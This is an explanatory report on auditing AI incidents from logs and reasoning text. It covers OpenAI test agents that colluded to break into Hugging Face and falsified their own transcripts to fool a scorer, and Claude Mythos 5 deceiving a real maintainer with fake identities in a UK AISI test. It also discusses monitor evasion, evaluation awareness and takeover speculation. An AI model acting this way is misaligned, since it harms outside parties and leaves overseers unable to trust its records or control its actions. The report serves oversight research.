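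The Act partly addresses this objection by requiring logs only of events relevant to its three purposes and by letting data protection law shorten the retention period. Companies can also replace names with codes, but a combination of salary, job and date may still identify someone. Removing those details would protect the applicant but stop an auditor from running the application again.

If a log uses a hash chain, deleting an applicant's data from an old entry to protect their privacy would break the chain. Engineers can avoid this by storing the data separately and logging only its hash, calculated with a secret random number so that nobody can identify the data by guessing. When the company deletes the data and the random number, the chain stays intact, but auditors can no longer read the input.

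The EU delayed the rules partly because it expected companies to pay significantly more if the rules took effect before the standards were ready. Small companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but Article 12 has no lighter version for them.

Storage should be a small part of the cost. If each loan entry is ten kilobytes, a million entries take up ten gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. A million agent transcripts of one megabyte each would take up a terabyte, about the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. Companies will probably spend more on building the logging software, securing the records and paying people to read them.

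A company could save money and protect privacy by keeping full records of only a random sample of decisions. This can work well for a fairness audit but works badly for investigating rare failures. If a company keeps full records of 1% of decisions and its system fails dangerously once, there is a 99% chance that it will have no full record of the failure.

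## The Hugging Face break-in: an outside investigation from agent transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had kept long transcripts of what the agents did and wrote, and it let three outside researchers study them. The researchers started with an event and had to work out from the transcripts who had done what and why, whereas a hiring audit starts with a measure and looks for a gap.

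### What happened in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. OpenAI ran every agent in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to have no internet access, and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. Some tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

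The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. The main events followed quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join in, and some run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
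| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not learn of this until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It had also missed an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the same service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

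Hugging Face's own records confirm the break-in. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The basic facts therefore don't depend on OpenAI's logs, but almost everything known about how the agents organised themselves comes from those logs.

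### The terms of the investigation

The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models, which did most of the analysis. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

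OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to hide their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked to include the last question.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were also excluded. In July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for companies to investigate both the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives, but the August investigation covered only the motives.

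OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. Apart from one earlier transcript, the evidence the investigators saw began on 7 July, because OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the software service on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages.

### From logs to findings

The evidence consisted of a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought.

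Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading.

The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. For every stretch of text, the model listed any relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up what it found. The investigators themselves read selected parts of the transcripts and many of the messages.

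The investigators traced how ideas spread by matching messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. They found, for example, that one agent posted a way into Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it, and hundreds more then dropped other projects to use it.

They also needed to know when each action happened, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Agents sometimes checked the time during a task, so the investigators used those times as fixed points and estimated the rest. If the clock read 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 300, step 250 probably happened at about 14:05. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the times around them. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test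 is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one.

Finally, the investigators had to find out how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
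| Found neither | 1 |

Greenblatt and his colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for the first figure and about 86% to 97% for the second. The sample also measures the share of messages, not agents, so it could miss agents that joined the attack but seldom posted. It covers only the main board, and agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on Hugging Face itself, though the investigators' searches suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic.

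### Scale and motive

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test before they attacked Hugging Face, although early accounts held that they had attacked it to steal them. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Most of their later effort went into fooling this scorer, and they hoped to find out how it worked from material on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not included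 the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

The evidence on individual motives is less precise than this account may suggest. An AI agent labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave, during the busiest hour, for joining the attack. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

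OpenAI's report, published on the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. That partly motivated many of them, but it does not explain why agents with a working method for producing answers spent days investigating the scorer. Platformer repeated the earlier account in its column *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, then corrected it after reading the investigators' findings.

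### What the reasoning text added

Some of these findings could have come from a log of actions and messages alone. Others needed the chain of thought:

| Finding | From actions and messages | From reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated | Enough to establish it | Not needed |
| About 700 joined the attack | Enough in clear cases | Helps where the purpose of an action is unclear |
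| Agents could produce the answers before the attack | Enough, since they posted the method and a check of it | Not needed |
| Most joined to learn about the scorer | Suggestive | Needed |
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Shows only that their instructions ruled it out | Needed |
| No agent alerted a person | Enough | Shows that a few considered it |
| Agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people | Cannot settle it, since both might read the same log | Needed |

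One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. An action log would show both agents attacking Hugging Face but could not rule out that they had misunderstood their instructions. The reasoning text also showed that one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

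There are better grounds for trusting the chain of thought in this case than in the hiring tests, where models' rationales left out race and gender even when these changed the decision. That result is still a reason for auditors to be cautious here, but the agents' statements counted against them, and their actions fit what they wrote. Several agents agreed to risk or end their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which would make little sense if each had wanted only the answer to its own task. A search for agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning text found none.

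The reasoning text is weaker evidence of which motives the agents lacked. The searches found very little reasoning about deceiving people, and the clearest examples were misleading descriptions that agents attached to malicious files. But a motive may have influenced an agent even if it doesn't appear in the agent's stated reasoning.

### How two more visits changed the evidence

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. If the investigation had ended there, its findings would have been much weaker.

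| Visit | Transcripts | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A first draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Timestamps, message tracing and a first test of coverage |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, partly overlapping with the earlier set | Near-complete coverage and the discovery of falsified entries |

The investigators received the full copy of the message board late on the last day of their first visit. OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in, which favoured agents that had done something conspicuous. On the second visit, the investigators tested this set with 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in the set. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated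 the test with about 300 messages about the attack and matched a quarter of them. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, it estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board's location. The rule did not depend on anyone's opinion of which agents mattered, and the investigators could test the result. The transcripts showed the context of most messages, and that some of the investigators' earlier readings were wrong. For example, they had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others.

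Cotra gives a personal account of the investigation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She arrived believing that the agents were trying to get the answer key, and learned only on the second-to-last day how far they had gone to manipulate their own transcripts.

### False and missing entries

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, agents had deliberately falsified entries about what a command had done. They were developing this as a way to fool the scorer, but it affected the same records that the investigators were reading. A hash chain would not have revealed the falsification, because the entries were already false when the software recorded them.

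Every falsified entry the investigators found was a small test and easy to recognise. They argue that if agents had gone on to falsify records on a large scale, the search would probably have found some intermediate cases. This is reasonable, but it assumes the search could detect such cases. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries altogether, and the later one missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified entries. The true share is therefore probably above 7%.

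According to OpenAI's report, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Greenblatt and his colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but it does not say so, and the investigators did not see its report before publication.

Agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries. The investigators saw no successful attempt in the transcripts but could not rule one out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service that hosted it, so an agent could also have changed old messages before then. The investigators thought this unlikely, since agents had little reason to do it.

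Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity. The sandboxes sometimes reset and erased the most recent part of the record, and some transcripts stopped early. The investigators estimated that resets had removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. A gap that small has little effect on a count of agents, but it could hide a rare event. Many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators did not know why, and they could not tell how those agents would have tried to pass the test.

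### AI agents as investigators

The AI agents that read the transcripts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Checking was slow because the messages were hard to understand out of context, as were many of the agents' write-ups.

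The errors may also have favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI agent that summarised the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review it, that agent suggested the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

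GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, running about 5% of the agents. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators saw no sign that their AI readers had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie. Critics saw this as the method's most serious flaw, since a model inclined to help other agents might also cover for them. They asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model.

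This problem affects some findings more than others. The counts of messages came from simple text searches that anyone with the data could repeat. Matches claimed in the tracing test can also be checked, because each either contains the message or does not. A search that finds nothing leaves no match to check. The AI readers found no attempt to alert a person in 1,300 transcripts. By the rule of three, this would put the true rate below about 1 in 430 if the readers had missed nothing and the agents had acted independently, but the readers did miss things and the agents copied one another.

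The investigators point out that a team of people could not have done the same work in six days. They could have relied less on AI by reading a random sample of transcripts in full, but even 20 transcripts of a million tokens each would take one person about six months. It would have been more practical to have a second model from another developer label the same transcripts, so that people could check the cases where the two models disagreed.

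### Redaction and independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the research model, how often sandboxes reset, and how large the agents' budgets were. The investigators say at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves, but the investigators' assurance is better than OpenAI's alone.

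OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Critics argued that the investigation was not independent because OpenAI had chosen the period, supplied the data and computing credits, and edited the result, and could refuse to invite METR next time. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they realised that the agents' cooperation had begun before the period they could study.

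The investigators acknowledged part of this problem in their report. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, they wrote, and they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions and described OpenAI's openness as an excellent precedent. They said the agreed scope excluded the question of causes.

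METR was not fully independent by the strict definition, because it had a stake in OpenAI's goodwill. Some parts of its report therefore call for more caution than others. The report found that agents had falsified OpenAI's transcripts, and its account of the motive differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI had no obvious interest in either, so their inclusion is evidence that the investigators could reach unwelcome conclusions. Pressure to stay on good terms would more probably affect the report's tone or which questions the investigators pursued. If METR had withdrawn, it would have protected its reputation for independence, but the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

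The objection to the period is harder to answer. OpenAI ended the period on 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, however, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence could not rule out that agents had left copies of themselves running inside OpenAI, though he doubted that they had. The investigators could not check because they had no transcripts from after 13 July.

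### Cause and frequency

The transcripts show in detail how these agents behaved over about six days, but not how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose transcripts of agents that used the message board. To calculate a rate, the investigators would also have needed data on agents that never found the board, or that found a similar opportunity and ignored it. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but the published report doesn't give an exact number. The share that used the board would be about 6% if there were 20,000 agents and 1.5% if there were 80,000.

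Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. She presents this as her personal view and bases it on a comparison with milder incidents from six months earlier. The investigation did not measure the trend between those incidents and this one.

The cause is also uncertain, though impossible tasks probably contributed. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But agents stop once they solve their task, so those with unsolvable tasks also spend more time looking for other options. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. The effects of task difficulty and time spent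 are therefore hard to separate.

OpenAI also looked for causes in training by reviewing the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the research model. It found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task as training went on. They sometimes earned a reward for it, which made the behaviour more likely to recur. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. This is a plausible explanation for what happened in July, but only OpenAI has seen the evidence, and the investigators' agreement did not let them check it.

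To test these explanations, an investigator could run the same agents again and change one thing, as in a matched-application test, such as making the tasks solvable, reducing the budget or giving different instructions. Instructions seem to matter a great deal, since OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its public products. But Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt the agents received in July.

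The investigators could not run such experiments on the research model because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just led a break-in. OpenAI still has the model in restricted storage and could let investigators test it in a more secure environment.

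## Claude Mythos in UK government tests: stated reasons and suspicion of being tested

The Hugging Face investigators had good reason to trust the agents' reasoning text, because it matched the agents' actions and often counted against them. In the same month, another model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked real people while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing it. In its reasoning text, the model repeatedly described these people as part of an exercise. Two investigations have since examined whether that reasoning explains the attack.

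### What happened in the test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, each of which had to retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, AISI left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour.

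UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

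Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. The 21% is therefore a better measure of this batch of runs than of the model's general tendency.

The exercise was also flawed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that in some runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Impossible tasks probably contributed to the Hugging Face break-in too. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training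 needed such instructions.

### Two investigations by interested parties

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. Neither investigation was strictly independent, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. The two organisations shared findings as they worked, and a few researchers from each could read the unredacted transcripts. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation, for an outside review.

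| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the result | Ran the test and allowed internet access | Built and sells the model |
| Records examined | Mainly the most serious run | That run and the eight others in which Mythos 5 broke the rules |
| Comparison with newer models | Far fewer attacks | Far fewer attacks |
| Explanation for the improvement | Better training or suspicion of being tested; cannot tell which | Better training may have contributed |

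In the eight other runs, Anthropic found more attempts to break into accounts, spread malware and manipulate AI systems that review code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement concerns how the model treated the maintainer, not whether its private reasoning was honest.

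To answer that question, AISI's researchers needed the full chain of thought, which outsiders often cannot see. Some companies release only a summary written by a second model. When AISI repeated the exercise with summaries, 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. AISI thinks these refusals came from the summarising model, and one also appears in the record of the original attack. An auditor with only the summaries could have concluded that Mythos 5 had objected to what it was doing.

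### The claim that the targets were simulated

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", including in its notes. When a long task produces more text than a model can handle, software replaces the earlier record with a summary, and the model continues from that. Mythos 5's summary described real people and services as simulated, so the model could later have treated a wrong guess from early in the run as an established fact.

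Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the notes caused the model to submit its malicious code. They took the summary from just before the submission and replaced the misleading labels with neutral ones. They then added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from the edited notes for up to 50 turns, while other software simulated replies from the outside world so that nobody was at risk. The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

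With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. That result would have had less than a 5% chance if its true rate of continuing were below about 89%.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). The model mostly obeyed this instruction, but facts that should have made it unnecessary had no visible effect.

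The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. The edited notes still listed the attack among the next steps, so they gave the model conflicting guidance. Users also normally set limits in their main instructions, where a model might be more likely to follow them.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, including these:

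| Argument that the maintainer is simulated | Share of responses | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use one |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | It assumes that the attack is the solution |
| The project matches the theme of the exercise | 21% | Mythos 5 found it by searching for that theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 |

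Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers based their list of kinds of invalid argument on answers they had already seen, and used Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, to count the arguments. But they published an example of nearly every kind, so readers can check that the logic is bad.

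### Error, bias or idle text

The evidence could fit three explanations. Mythos 5 may have made a sincere error, in which case correcting the error should stop the attack. It may have engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting the evidence it saw in whatever way let it continue the task. Or the reasoning text may have had no influence on the attack, in which case changing the model's conclusion should not change its actions.

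The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions, which is strong evidence against a simple error. They don't prove that the model was considering the right answer while it attacked, because a direct question prompts a model to consider harm in a way that a hacking task does not. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The reasoning text mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model.

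The size of the mismatch between the models' answers and actions also depends on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

AISI's best evidence of motivated reasoning comes from the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, in which the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid arguments. Its answers were moving away from the evidence. An AI reader, which saw the results of the model's actions but not its reasoning, judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs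 and towards a link in one.

Anthropic had found a similar pattern in September, when it assessed separate incidents from its own tests. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed each result from that run to fresh copies of the model without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original had been to take the results as signs of a real system. The comparison is limited because the original model had been told that there was no internet access and the copies had not. That instruction would have made even an unbiased reader more inclined to suspect a simulation.

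Two other findings from the September assessment are harder to reconcile with an honest mistake. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. In several places, it also responded to signs of the real internet by reasoning that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. If it would have taken the same step either way, its belief in a simulation did not determine the choice.

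Anthropic also restarted the run from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, responded differently in the same kind of experiment. It had correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often, so its stated reason does seem to have influenced what it did. Because results can differ between models, an auditor has to run the experiment on each one.

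For Mythos 5, a simple error is the least likely of the three explanations. The other two are difficult to separate because both predict that new facts will not stop the attack. One way to test them would be to edit the model's reasoning so that it concludes the maintainer is real. If the model then stopped, its written reasoning would be affecting its actions, and the fault would lie in how it reached its conclusions. If it continued the attack, the written reasoning would have no effect on what it did. Studying the model's activations may eventually help too. Anthropic's analysis of them found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated.

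Anthropic had itself relied on the reasoning text when it announced on 30 July that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and accepted that it should not have made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Automated monitors can make the same mistake. When Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents in its own tests, its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. But a newer set, which reviews the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. An auditor can reduce this risk by having one reader judge the actions and their results without seeing the reasoning, as AISI did, and only then comparing them with the reasoning.

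### Reasons that models leave out

Mythos 5 discussed the important question at length but reached the wrong answer. Most research on faithfulness concerns a different failure, in which a model's text omits something that influenced its decision. For example, models that screened résumés did not mention that race and gender had influenced their decisions.

The best-known early test was reported in a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so an honest explanation would include the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings that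 rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do so almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the method, which works like a matched-application test, is still useful. The models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions, which seems to count against the suggestion that models explain themselves more faithfully when a task is hard. But a hard exam question is different from a task so long that the model has to write out its plans, as the Hugging Face agents did.

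A developer can also make a model's reasoning text less faithful by penalising what it contains. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning, but it often still cheated.

The same thing could happen by accident if a penalty meant for a model's behaviour also affected its written reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone could then wrongly conclude that it had improved, because the reasoning no longer mentioned the problem.

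When a model's chain of thought shows no sign of cheating, an outsider cannot tell from it whether training stopped the cheating or only removed mentions of it. The auditor therefore needs other evidence from the company, such as training records and interviews with the staff who set the rewards, and a way to detect cheating that does not rely on the model's account.

AISI suspects that training also produced the bad reasoning in Mythos 5, though in a different way. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks may favour reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model continue, whether or not it is true. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, since they could not see how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which counts against the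 simplest version of AISI's hypothesis. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause.

### Why newer models behaved better

To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each, the model had a permitted target and notes describing earlier failed attempts, and it could try to reach the goal by attacking an uninvolved outsider. AISI counted the runs in which each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to one:

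| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Of the two models with a rate of zero, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore reflect a lack of skill, and the rates for its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, fit that explanation. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

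Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, which Anthropic attributes partly to training. In an experiment for its September assessment, it added more alignment exercises to a model's training and found less biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included. AISI points out that the later models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, and AISI says it cannot separate this effect from a real improvement.

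Both could be true. Anthropic's experiment is evidence about cause, but it measured biased reasoning, not attacks. AISI compared models that differ in many other ways, so its comparison cannot show that suspicion caused the good behaviour. The evidence better supports AISI's more modest claim that the cause is unknown.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that the problem persists. In its simulated version of the software library incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI's rates for those two newer models were 1% and 0.3%, so the rate depends on the exercise as well as the model. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's task had no solution within its rules. In every case, the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what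 the 30% implies for real use.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that Mythos 5 could misbehave this badly. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because of the incidents. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

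### Suspicion of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues separate two forms of suspicion because they distort test results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely because it expects no victims, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. If it thinks somebody is checking its alignment, it may behave better than usual and look safer than it is.

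The first form complicated the result for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. AISI therefore could not tell how far the model's 32% attack rate would apply to real systems, and left the model out of its main analysis of the July incident.

The second form has become very common in Anthropic's models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to a November report by Help Net Security, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, and warned that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

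The 96% figure counts any case in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, even if it quickly dismissed the idea, so it does not show how often the model was convinced. Other ways of measuring suspicion can give very different figures for the same model. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of its runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The question may have revealed a suspicion that the model had not written down or created a new one.

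Suspicion can also be measured a third way, from the model's internal activations. Researchers compare activations from obvious tests with those from cases that are obviously not tests, and look for a pattern that distinguishes them. They can then check how strongly the pattern appears in a new case, whatever the model writes. This measure can come out higher than a count of written suspicions, because it can detect suspicion that the model never mentions. It can also come out lower, because the pattern may be weak when the model mentions suspicion only in passing. The result depends on the examples and on where the researchers set the threshold, and the pattern may partly track something else, such as artificial-sounding text. An auditor should not expect this measure to match one based on the reasoning text, because the two measure different things.

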